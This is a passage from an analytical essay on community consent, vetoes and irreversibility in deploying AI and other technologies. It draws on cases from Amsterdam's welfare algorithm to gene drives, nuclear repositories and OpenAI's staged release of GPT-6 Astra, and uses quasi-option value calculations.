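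Detroit is a weaker example than it first appears. For the 2020 vote, the paper analyses a public radio station's report that quotes Petty's objection. Council members heard her and outvoted her side. They may have reduced her argument about race to a preference about police tools, as the paper argues, or most of them may have understood her and disagreed.

Amsterdam's records fit the claim even less well. In its own account, the city recorded that the Participation Council wanted the project stopped, and included the objection about democratic control. Officials did favour input that was easy to absorb, since the developers acted mainly on the part of the advice that they could turn into a change to the model.

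Oakland adopted a text by local privacy campaigners into its official principles, which now state that accountability "requires more than serving as a passive receptacle for feedback". An official record can therefore contain a demanding standard that came from outside the government. In their paper, Pandey and Saxena call Oakland a partial escape from the trap they describe, because it has a binding rule made in advance, an independent oversight body, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reviews. They interpret the commission's later troubles, a lack of staff and uncooperative police, as the trap reappearing at a higher level. These troubles are poor evidence for a theory about documentation, because they would hamper any oversight body, however it kept its records.

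The theory may also be too hard to disprove. If success counts as a partial escape from the trap and failure as the trap in a new place, hardly any result can count against it. According to the paper, one result that would is a well-designed co-design process that gave a community real accountability over a public AI system without outside legal authority. The paper reports finding no such case.

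Albany, Oregon, comes fairly close. The city turned off its one AI licence-plate camera in February 2026 because councillors wanted to hear more from residents. KLCC's *Albany City Council decides against reactivating Flock camera* (2026) reports that the police then hosted two community meetings, and an advisory commission recommended turning the camera back on and installing three more. Dozens of residents came to the council meeting, many with signs against the cameras, and the council voted 4–2 to end the programme. This was a campaign and not co-design, so it doesn't refute the theory on its own terms, but it does show that a demand for non-deployment can succeed without any special legal right.

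Two months later, Costa Mesa in California decided the other way. The Los Angeles Times' *Costa Mesa will keep Flock Safety cameras, renegoiate terms of city’s contract* (2026) describes four hours of testimony in which nearly 75 speakers criticised the same company's cameras and one former police chief supported them. The council voted 6–1 to keep the cameras but decided to seek stricter terms for sharing the images. In both cities residents could only give advice, and the result depended on who sat on the council.

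### Binding rights of workers and Indigenous peoples

Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer must get the agreement of the works council, which the employees elect, before it introduces technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. The council's silence doesn't count as consent. The courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, either can call a conciliation board with equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair, and the board's decision replaces their agreement.

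This is collective consent with an arbitrator, so neither side can block the other indefinitely. The law also addresses the problem Oakland's volunteers had. Since 2021, it has treated outside expertise as necessary when a works council has to assess an AI system, and the employer has to pay for it.

In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court ruled on how far the right extends. A company had allowed its employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools through private accounts in a web browser, and the works council asked the court to stop this. The court refused because the employer couldn't see what employees did in their own accounts and so couldn't use the tools to monitor them. The result would probably have been different if employees had used company accounts with usage logs.

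The case shows how narrow the right is. Public employees have staff councils with similar powers, so if the benefits city were in Germany, its caseworkers might be able to hold up a program that counts how many flags each of them clears in a day. But they couldn't do so on the grounds that the program delays other people's rent. Many private workplaces also have no works council, because the employees have never elected one.

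Indigenous peoples have a claim to *free, prior and informed consent*. This means that nobody pressures them, governments ask before deciding, and people get the information they need. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) prohibits relocating them without such consent. For laws and projects that affect them or their lands, it requires states to consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Governments often conclude that they may proceed without consent after an honest attempt to get it, while many Indigenous organisations insist that a people must be able to say no. The declaration isn't legally binding, though some countries have included consent in their own laws.

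Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of the Māori language to record phrases and used the recordings to build speech recognition. It considers itself their guardian and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori, so outside companies can't simply buy them. But refusing to share data protects a community only as long as developers need that data. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition system it released in 2022, partly on Māori speech from the web, and Te Hiku's staff objected that it had done so without Māori consent.

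### The case for and against a veto

Organisations sometimes abandon AI systems voluntarily. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) sorts the causes into six groups. One is feedback and resistance from stakeholders, and others include high costs, poor data and legal worries. The reasons often have little to do with ethics. An organisation has good reason to drop a system that is expensive or doesn't work, but much less reason to drop one that works well for it and harms other people, so affected people may need a veto over the latter.

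A veto can help even if nobody uses it. If the claimants' association can block expansion to the second district, the city has a reason to ask in spring what would make the program acceptable, and to answer the question about subletters before the decision to expand. If the association can only advise, officials can wait for its letter and then ignore it.

The oldest objection to requiring every individual's consent is that one person can hold up everyone else. Van de Poel rejected such a requirement for this reason. If each of the 4,000 households in the pilot district had a one in a thousand chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 2% (0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰). A household that knew the city needed its signature could also demand something unrelated in return.

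This is a good argument against giving everybody a veto over the whole program, but a representative body could hold one. The city could require a majority and written reasons, limit the veto to the next stage, and send disputes to an arbitrator, much as German law does. Each limit makes obstruction harder but also removes some protection. If the arbitrator nearly always sides with the city, the association can in practice only give advice.

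Majority decisions create a different problem, since the majority may be willing to sacrifice a minority. Suppose the program pays most applicants faster but often delays the 200 households that sublet. A vote among all 40,000 households would probably approve it. Amsterdam had a real conflict of this kind when developers reduced the model's bias against foreigners and its bias against full-time parents increased. A council of parents could reasonably have vetoed the change even if a council of migrants had reasonably agreed to it.

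The city could give a separate veto to each group that faces a particular risk. But if five groups each have an independent 20% chance of objecting, at least one will object about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and the city would first have to know which groups to ask. The city could also prohibit some harms regardless of any vote. A ban on discrimination protects subletters or parents without requiring them to organise or win a majority, but only if the law covers them.

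Elected officials may also ask why fifteen appointed people should be able to overrule them. This is a fair question where an elected council has debated a system and voted for it, but less so where officials developed the system for years before informing the council, as in Amsterdam. A veto for the Participation Council there might have brought the elected members into the discussion much sooner.

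Finally, a veto can deprive other people of benefits. Chappidi and Singh mention research in which members of the public were wary of technological fixes but also feared losing the benefits some of the systems could offer. Stopping a system also leaves the old practice in place. Amsterdam returned to screening by caseworkers, although the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The city has promised a report on caseworker bias but has postponed it several times.

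In this case the lost benefits are mostly hypothetical, because the journalists' data show no clear improvement over the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the old process discriminatory. But its members could only respond to the project the city proposed. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare and never apply. A veto over Smart Check would not have let the council make the city build one.

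## Errors that cannot be undone

When Amsterdam ended Smart Check, caseworkers took over the screening again. The city had run the pilot for only a few months and still employed people who could do the work without a model. But it couldn't undo the investigations the model had already triggered. Premise 7 is that stopping still prevents or repairs the harm. In Amsterdam, stopping protected people who applied later but did little for those in the pilot.

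### Release, harm and arrangement

The release of a system, the harm it does, and the arrangements that grow up around it may each be irreversible. The city in the benefits example can switch its program off in an afternoon, so the release is reversible, but a family that lost its flat in March doesn't get it back.

A company cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. While it runs the model only on its own servers, it can correct a fault for every user at once or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, strangers have copies and can retrain them to remove the safeguards. After OpenAI published the small version of GPT-2, it could still change its plans for the larger versions, but it couldn't recall the small one. A company can learn a lot by hosting a model for a year before publishing the weights, but this tests the model with the company's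 safeguards in place, so it is poor evidence of what people will do with a copy that has none.

A reversible release can still do irreversible harm. If a triage program sends a dying patient home, the hospital can switch the program off, but it can't undo the patient's death. If a court takes a six-year-old from her parents because of a mistaken risk score and returns her at nine, she has lost three years with them. The state can apologise and pay compensation, as the Dutch government has done since the childcare-benefits affair, but it can't give her those years back. Other harms can be partly undone. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's book on cost-benefit analysis, notes that a replanted forest may look much like the original and still differ ecologically. Similarly, an evicted family may find another flat, but far from the children's school.

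Officials can often repair a harm if they act before a certain date. Suppose a landlord gives notice after ten weeks without rent. The city's stopping rule counts families who have waited over a month, so the city has about six weeks left to pay them. If the rule counted evictions instead, the city would act only after the families had lost their homes. The city could also pay flagged families first and check their applications afterwards. A wrong flag would then take up some of a caseworker's time. If the city had paid too much, the family would owe it money, which is also a hardship, but the city can cancel the debt.

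The arrangement becomes irreversible more slowly, as caseworkers leave. Suppose the city receives 3,000 applications a month and a caseworker needs two hours to check one without the program, so checking them all takes 6,000 hours, or forty caseworkers. If only ten caseworkers are left after two years, they can check 750 applications a month, and the other 2,250 families would have to wait if the city switched the program off. Unless officials were willing to pay people unchecked, they might keep a program that wrongly delays 200 families a month because stopping it would delay more. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines irreversible decisions by the expected cost of reversing them, including legal, financial and political costs. This definition fits arrangements like this one well, but it doesn't fit deaths, which nobody can reverse.

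### Collingridge's dilemma

This kind of dependence is one half of the dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980 and that van de Poel took as his starting point. Collingridge wrote that by the time a technology's harmful effects are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage in depth with Collingridge's arguments, including his remedies. He favoured technologies with a low *control cost*, meaning the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. When that cost is unknown, he recommended options with low fixed costs, so that a wrong choice wastes little money. He also advised keeping several technical options open and avoiding decisions that can't be made in small steps. He treated long lead times, large units, high capital costs and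 specialised infrastructure as warning signs.

The benefits city could follow this advice by renting the program by the month and storing applications in a format that other programs can read. It could also have caseworkers process one application in ten by hand, so that some of them keep the skill. At 300 applications a month, this would take four caseworkers' time. Competition makes such precautions harder to justify. Collingridge thought competition reduces the number of options and makes influential people less critical, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop exploring alternatives.

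He also gave affected groups a stronger role than most of the projects described so far. He thought learning by trial and error requires "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". But Genus and Stirling point out that he didn't explain how to determine who is affected or how weaker groups could actually influence a decision. The effect of a veto also depends on what it applies to. If each group can block the next stage, the city doesn't go further when they disagree, but if each can block any change, the company that sold the program could prevent the city from switching it off.

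History suggests that the dilemma is only a tendency. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators often gained control despite starting late, especially where they already understood how a pollutant does harm, even if the technology that emitted it was new. For example, governments made car manufacturers cut emissions after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. Control was slower and more contentious where scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by certain gases.

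The article places artificial intelligence in another difficult group, technologies whose single name covers many different capabilities and risks. A rule aimed at the name can easily cover the wrong activities. The article also qualifies its success stories, counting late catch-up as success only if nature withstands the delay without collapse or irreversible change. By that standard, a city that corrects its program after a hundred families have been evicted has caught up too late to help them.

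### Quasi-option value

When a decision is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain, keeping the choice open has value if people will know more later. Economists call this *quasi-option value*. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, worked out how much it can be worth.

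Suppose a country is considering a system that it can never withdraw, and that there are two periods of five years each. With a probability of 0.9, the system is good and full use yields 10 in each period. Otherwise it is harmful and loses 60 in each period. Launching it at once has an expected value of

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 120 = 6.

This is more than the zero the country gets by never launching, so an official who compared only these two options would launch. Suppose instead that the country waits one period and research reveals in the meantime whether the system is good. The country then launches only if it is, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it waits and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble with one period less, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so waiting is better than launching now only because the country learns something.

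There are two ways to calculate the quasi-option value here, and under both the country should wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare waiting with and without the new information, which gives 9 − 3 = 6. They call this a kind of tax on development. An official who ignores the chance of learning would value launching at 6 and waiting at 3. Deducting the tax lowers the value of launching to 0, so the official would correctly choose to wait. The OECD compares waiting with the best option available if the country had to commit today, which gives 9 − 6 = 3.

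An irreversible decision can still be right, as Arrow and Fisher emphasised. If the chance of a harmful system were 5% instead of 10%, launching at once would be worth 13, and waiting to learn whether the system is harmful would be worth 9.5. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

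The result also depends on whose losses the country counts. If officials overlook landlords and people who never applied, they might put the loss at 40 a period instead of 60. Launching at once would then seem to be worth 10, and they would wrongly prefer it to waiting. Affected people can correct this mistake even if they know nothing about the probabilities. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than basic questions about what the forests were worth.

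### Pilots that do the full harm

In the example, the country learned the truth through research while it waited. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning*. It is common in conservation, where biologists can study the plants in a forest without clearing it. Under *dependent learning*, people find out only by going ahead, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, and how much is needed depends on how quickly a small amount produces the information.

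A pilot is a case of dependent learning. Suppose the country gives the system to 5% of the population and learns by the end of the first period whether the system is good or harmful, but can't withdraw the pilot either. If gains and losses are proportional to exposure, the first period is worth 5% of 3, or 0.15. In the second period, the country expects 9 from launching a good system, minus 0.3 because a harmful pilot would continue. The total for both periods is 8.85.

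Now suppose a harmful system does all its damage even at 5%, for example because people copy it and use it everywhere. The country still gets only 5% of the benefits in the first period but risks the full loss of 60 in both periods, so the pilot is worth 0.45 + 9 − 12 = −2.55.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Wait, and the truth emerges | 9 |
| 5% pilot, harm shrinks with exposure | 8.85 |
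| Launch at once | 6 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 3 |
| Never launch | 0 |
| 5% pilot, full harm in both periods | −2.55 |

Staging therefore helps only where harm scales roughly with exposure. In this example, the pilot is better than an immediate launch if it causes less than about 29% of the full harm. If it causes more than about 79%, the country would do better never to use the system. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some conclusions about all-or-nothing decisions need to change when partial development is possible.

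Being able to withdraw the pilot would also help. If the country could end it after the first period, and less exposure meant less harm, the pilot would be worth 9.15, slightly more than waiting for research to reveal the truth.

These figures assume that the pilot always reveals a harmful system. If it does so only half the time, and the country launches whenever it sees no harm, the value of the proportional pilot falls from 8.85 to 6, which is no better than launching at once. Even a pilot with thousands of people can easily miss rare harms.

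### Speed limits for a technology

A firm may want to launch sooner than is best for society. If a firm in the example received all the gains but bore only a third of the losses, launching at once would be worth 14 to it, and waiting to learn the truth would be worth 9. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines how a regulator should deal with such a firm when people learn both *by doing*, as use grows, and *by waiting*, as time passes.

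In the model, a technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. At each date the firm chooses a level of development or deployment, which can never fall. A higher level does more good if the technology is good and more harm if it is bad. The firm and the regulator both learn as the level rises and as time passes, and the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. Some information may require both wide use and time. For example, a side effect might become visible only after many people have used a product for several years.

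The regulator can use taxes, caps or a mixture. Koh and Sanguanmoo first work out which path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. An *adaptive speed limit* caps the firm at this path at every date. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns, and the firm can go more slowly without paying anything. In the example, if research will reveal whether the system is good, the cap is zero in the first period. In the second period, it rises to full use if the system is good and stays at zero otherwise.

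The first theorem shows that no other policy in the model gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the firm privately learns and however risk-seeking it is. Society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself. The intuition is that the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so if bad news persuades even the firm to stay below the cap, society benefits from its restraint. The second theorem shows that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that is also *time-consistent* if there are finitely many levels of technology. This means that the regulator will not later have an alternative that is never worse for society and sometimes better.

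The guarantee can unnecessarily restrict a safe system. If the firm discovers in the first period that its system is safe, it must still keep deployment under the cap until the regulator knows this too.

The theorems also depend on assumptions that don't fit every system. They assume that gains and losses change continuously with the level, so a small enough step does little harm. That is false for an AI model whose first published copy makes the full damage possible. They also assume that the level can never fall. This is too pessimistic for a program that a city can switch off, so a speed limit based on this assumption would probably be too strict. Finally, they assume a single firm that is at least as risk-seeking as society. A hospital that is afraid of lawsuits may be too cautious, and a cap can't make it go faster.

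Koh and Sanguanmoo show that waiting can also give time to develop safeguards, and they extend their results to this case. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them, and call these matters for democratic deliberation. Affected people could therefore help to set the limits, especially by explaining how serious the losses would be.

In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach the stricter conclusion that detection and reversal can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. However, they assume that no review can intercept the irreversible action. This assumption doesn't hold where a caseworker can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, as in the benefits city.

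### The harm that delay does

Waiting can do irreversible harm as well. If a diagnostic program works, some patients it could have saved may die while it is still in a silent trial. A child-protection tool that would have identified a child in danger doesn't help her if the county introduces it a year later. The OECD makes the same point about climate change. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may be irreversible too.

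The calculation can include the first-period gains that a country gives up by waiting. Suppose a good system yields 15 a period instead of 10, perhaps because it saves more lives. Launching immediately is then worth 15, while waiting to learn whether the system is good is worth only 13.5. The irreversibility of a launch isn't enough reason to wait when the deaths it would prevent are also irreversible.

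Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. That knowledge is a real benefit of learning by doing, but the lack of significant harm is weaker evidence, because a risky launch can turn out well by luck. In the original example, launching at once turns out well nine times out of ten and is still a worse choice than waiting to learn the truth.

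People harmed by delay are also less likely to take part in the decision. In the Toronto hospital, a family whose child had an invasive test that a working program might have avoided would have no reason to blame the silent trial. The family would also not be included in a panel of people whom a program had wrongly flagged. Organisers could invite patients who are waiting for better care and set a date after which officials must justify further delay, just as they would have to justify going ahead.

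### Gene drives and consent beyond the test site

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. A *gene drive* is a genetic element that copies itself from one chromosome to the other, so nearly all offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that transmit malaria, or stop them from carrying the parasite.

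A small release of such mosquitoes may not stay small. Suppose the copying always works, the drive doesn't weaken the insects and they mate at random. If the drive starts in a share *q* of all copies of the gene, its share after *n* generations is

1 − (1 − q)^(2ⁿ).

A drive that starts at 1% reaches 92% after eight generations, and one that starts at 0.1% reaches 87% after eleven. A pilot one tenth the size therefore delays the spread by about three generations, which takes mosquitoes only months. Real drives copy themselves less reliably than these figures assume, and insects can become resistant to them. Researchers are also working on drives designed to disappear after some generations. If these work, a small trial would again have mostly small effects.

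The research project Target Malaria planned its work in Burkina Faso in stages. In 2019, after seeking the community's agreement, it released genetically modified sterile male mosquitoes without a gene drive in the village of Bana. In August 2025 it released other modified males, also without a gene drive, elsewhere in the country, and the government suspended the project later that month. The villagers had agreed to releases that would end when the insects died out, and their consent to those trials can't be treated as consent to a release that continues by itself.

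A village also can't consent on behalf of the next valley or a neighbouring country. If every community must consent, any one of them can block the release everywhere, while malaria kills about 600,000 people a year worldwide. If one community can approve the release alone, it exposes all the others to a risk they may have refused. The best compromise is probably a decision by a body that represents the whole area where the mosquitoes could spread, but anyone outvoted would still have to live with the release.

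### Nuclear repositories and the municipal veto

Nuclear waste is easier in one respect, because it is supposed to stay where people bury it. Finland and Sweden can therefore give a veto to the municipality that would host a repository, although the Swedish government may override it in exceptional cases. In local referendums in 1995 and 1997, residents of Storuman and Malå, in northern Sweden, voted against further investigation, and the company responsible for the waste looked elsewhere. Eurajoki's council in Finland approved a repository in 2000, and Östhammar's council in Sweden approved one in 2020.

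Both municipalities that agreed already had nuclear power stations. Their residents knew the industry well, and many depended on it for jobs and tax revenue. They may have been better able to judge the risk because they knew the industry, or they may have found it harder to refuse because they depended on it. The northern municipalities' vetoes are clearer evidence that the right to veto worked, since the company left.

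Drawing the boundary of the host community can still be difficult. In Cumbria, in north-west England, two borough councils voted in January 2013 to continue the search for a site, but the county council voted against it, and the process ended there. The same resident could be in the majority in their borough and in the minority in the county.

A repository also takes decades to plan and build, so there are many gates before any waste arrives. Some countries try to keep the choice open even after that. French law requires that deep disposal remain reversible for at least a century so that later generations can reconsider it. The US National Research Council wanted similar reversibility for adaptive staging. But tunnels left open for this purpose need maintenance and guards, whereas a sealed repository is meant to protect people even if everyone forgets about it.

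The municipality's power to refuse the waste declines over time, so a veto is most valuable before construction. Once thousands of tonnes are underground, retrieving them requires money, equipment and another place that will accept them. If every municipality refuses, the existing waste stays in temporary storage near people who may never have agreed to keep it for so long.

### What carries over to AI

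The benefits program is more like a repository than a gene drive. It operates in one city, the city can withdraw it, and officials can name most of the people it may affect. A claimants' veto before the district pilot could therefore work much like a municipal veto. The veto would be less useful after the caseworkers have left, so the city would need to keep enough trained staff to make refusal realistic at later gates.

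Publishing a model's weights is like releasing a gene drive, because a release in one place can have effects everywhere. People who take part in a trial of the hosted model can consent to their own risks, but they can't consent to publication on behalf of people in other countries. The comparison is imperfect because weights don't reproduce by themselves, and many people may stop using an old model when a better one appears. Governments can also forbid companies to use a model for certain purposes, though this won't stop someone who already intends to break the law.

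The strictest gate should therefore come just before the first step that the developer cannot reverse. For a model, this is usually the publication of its weights rather than the start of a hosted trial. The city in the benefits example has no single step like this, because each caseworker who leaves makes it harder to go back. It could instead set a minimum number of trained staff and require approval to go below it.

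### Consenting for others and for descendants

Someone who agrees to a risky test permits others to do something to her that would otherwise wrong her, but she can't give that permission for her neighbour. If a benefits applicant joins a pilot, the widow who relies on his rent to pay her mortgage has not agreed to anything, even if he knows her situation and thinks she would agree.

Some people have limited authority to decide for others. Parents can enrol a child in medical research, although research rules usually let them accept only small risks unless the child may benefit. An elected city council can approve a program over the objections of some residents, because those residents are subject to its authority and can vote against its members at the next election. Neither reason applies to people outside the city, so the council can't consent on their behalf.

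Descendants can't authorise anyone to act for them. Goodin's two conditions for a guardian, knowledge and will, are also hard to meet. People today can be fairly confident that their descendants won't want poisoned groundwater, but know much less about what kind of welfare office they will want. Those who decide now also have their own interests at stake, since they receive the electricity or the savings and leave much of the risk to others.

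A further puzzle is what philosophers call the *non-identity problem*. A large enough policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so it affects who will exist. People born two centuries after a repository opens might never have been born without it, so it is hard to claim that the repository made them worse off. Most people still think it would be wrong to leave them a leaking repository. If that is right, the reason can't simply be that the decision made those particular people worse off.

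Finding the right person to sign cannot solve this, but those who decide today can give their descendants some power to decide for themselves by keeping records, setting aside money for repairs and making sure the decision can realistically be reversed. Every option they keep open creates work for someone later. French engineers will have to maintain tunnels that their great-grandparents chose not to seal. A city that wants future residents to be able to abandon its automated benefits program must keep training people to judge applications by hand, perhaps for decades in which nobody needs them.

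## Catastrophic errors and systems that affect everyone

A city that keeps training people to judge applications by hand can recover from almost any fault in its benefits program, because the city, its records, its budget and most of its staff will still be there afterward. But some errors could be so large that nobody would be left to recover from them.

Physicists had to consider such an error before the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, because some of them had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created. Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but Bostrom argues that people have to act on the best estimate they have at the time.

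The physicists had to rely on calculations to judge whether the Trinity test could ignite the atmosphere, because the smallest test able to show that danger would have done all the damage. Even a single bomb in a desert, which looked like a cautious first stage, would have killed people in every country if the atmosphere had burned. The project could not ask any of them for permission because it was secret.

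### Size and irreversibility

Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it, but a terminal harm kills or permanently cripples its victims. An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
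| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential disaster |

Irreversible errors can occur in any row of the table. A death in a drug trial is irreversible, but the doctors can still stop the trial and protect other patients. An existential disaster would leave nobody to protect. Catastrophic errors also include smaller disasters that leave survivors, such as the loss of a whole country's pensions.

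The worst outcome may also be too rare to appear in any stage. Suppose a power company wants an AI system to control the national grid, and experts think it equally likely that the system is safe or that it has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a catastrophic failure. After a two-year pilot without a failure, the probability that the system is dangerous falls from 50% to 49.95%. Lowering it to 25% would take almost 1,100 years without a failure. Running the system on a hundred separate regional grids could provide the same evidence in eleven years, but only if a failure in one could not spread to the others.

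### The argument from ruin

Bostrom concludes that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because people would have no chance to learn from the error. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make a similar argument about *ruin*, a loss from which there is no recovery. Their example is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the game. The combined argument has six steps.

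1. An action could ruin society as a whole.
2. Nobody can learn from such ruin afterwards.
3. A record without ruin is weak evidence that ruin will not come.
4. Small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them.
5. No benefit makes up for ruin.
6. If people suspect that an action could cause ruin and nobody can settle the question, those who propose it must show that it is safe.

If all six hold, nobody may find out by trying.

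Taleb and colleagues first ask whether a harm could spread through connected systems until it affects everyone, which narrows their argument to a few technologies. They think scientists can often answer this question without knowing how likely the harm is. They consider the dangers of nuclear energy comparatively limited but want severe restrictions on genetically modified organisms, a conclusion that many biologists reject. The benefits program clearly falls outside the argument, because even its worst fault would leave the rest of the country able to help.

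Taleb and colleagues use the financial crisis of 2008 to show how little a good record may prove. Economic data had been so stable since the 1980s that the period became known as "the great moderation". Meanwhile, financial firms had become more dependent on one another, so a shock to one could bring down many. In systems like this, the largest event can outweigh all the others combined. Suppose 999 failures cost a million euros each and the thousandth costs ten billion. An analyst who has seen only the first 999 would put the average cost at one million, but including the thousandth raises it to about eleven million.

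Small risks add up over repeated releases. If every release of a new AI model independently carried the same one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance would be about 10% after a thousand releases and 63% after ten thousand. But if people learned enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total would never exceed one in 5,000. Society has a chance of surviving forever only if the sum of all the risks it takes is finite. Much therefore depends on whether people learn from survivable errors how to avoid fatal ones.

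The fifth step is the weakest as Taleb and colleagues state it. They count ruin as infinite harm because it lasts forever, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But refusing a technology can also carry a risk of ruin. Suppose a new kind of vaccine has a one in a million chance of causing a global disaster, while going without it leaves a one in 10,000 chance that a pandemic causes one. The expected harm is infinite either way, so the calculation gives no basis for choosing. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, since life on Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. This reply covers old natural dangers but not an engineered pandemic. Bostrom's rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability that no existential disaster happens, avoids the problem and favours taking the vaccine.

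### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that taking risks makes life safer. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought that *resilience* (learning from errors and recovering in better shape) usually works better than *anticipation* (preventing errors in advance).

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a critical review of the book, sets out the book's three principles. The first is that nobody can ever be certain that something is safe. The second is that safety and harm come from the same acts and objects, so a ban that removes a danger may also remove a protection. The third is that the stability of a whole system depends on letting its parts take risks, because a system whose parts never face danger cannot adapt to new dangers. Contemporary Thinkers,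 a website about political thinkers, gives an example of the second principle. If a government bans a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for decades, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about.

Wildavsky also pointed out that society had become safer despite a constant supply of new hazards. Short objects that scientists discovered many of these hazards through careful monitoring, and that some of this monitoring might not have happened if governments had not tried to anticipate danger. The record has another weakness as evidence about ruin, because if an experiment had destroyed a society, no one there would be left to report it.

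Short's other main objection is about fairness. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who received which. Uncertain benefits for society as a whole are unlikely to comfort people who may suffer from somebody else's errors. The widow who misses a mortgage payment because of the benefits program could raise the same objection, even if the city's next program is better.

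Wildavsky could accept that nobody learns from ruin. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. His third principle also concerns the parts of a system, so it doesn't cover a trial that can destroy the whole system.

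Wildavsky and Taleb and colleagues mainly disagree about the sixth step, what to do when nobody knows. Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a change well and also know what to do about it. When they know little, he thought prevention would probably aim at the wrong danger and waste money that could have made people safer. Taleb and colleagues argue that the same ignorance is a reason for precaution, because the worst outcome has no upper limit. Each side is right about a different kind of error. The city can learn by trying if the worst case is a few hundred late rent payments, but if the worst case is human extinction, money spent on the wrong precaution is a small loss by comparison.

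AI developers make an argument like Wildavsky's for gradual release. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that releasing systems gradually gives people and institutions time to adapt and lets the company learn from real use. It added that it would change its plans if the dangers of release began to outweigh the benefits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, acknowledges that significant safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened. OpenAI therefore largely accepts that a good safety record is not enough. It disagrees with the ruin argument about the initial release, because it believes that a model with strong safeguards and few users can't do catastrophic damage. That depends on the safeguards, which the company itself judges.

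### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to make such a judgement in 2026. Its framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out this level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

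The release began two days later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name, would get Astra's full cyber capabilities at first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers received the model on 3 September and that other paying customers would follow, but not people on the free or cheapest plans.

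These stages limit who can use Astra, but not who can be harmed by it. An attacker could use it against a hospital on another continent whose patients had never heard of the model. In the benefits city, a stage also limits who can be harmed, because the program screens applicants in only one district. Starting with a small group still makes an attack with Astra less likely, since a few known organisations are less likely to launch one than a million strangers, but it doesn't reduce the number of people a single attack could reach.

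Under the April 2025 version of the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's posts on Astra's safety describe work with outside testers and industry partners, but they don't mention consulting people whom a cyberattack might harm.

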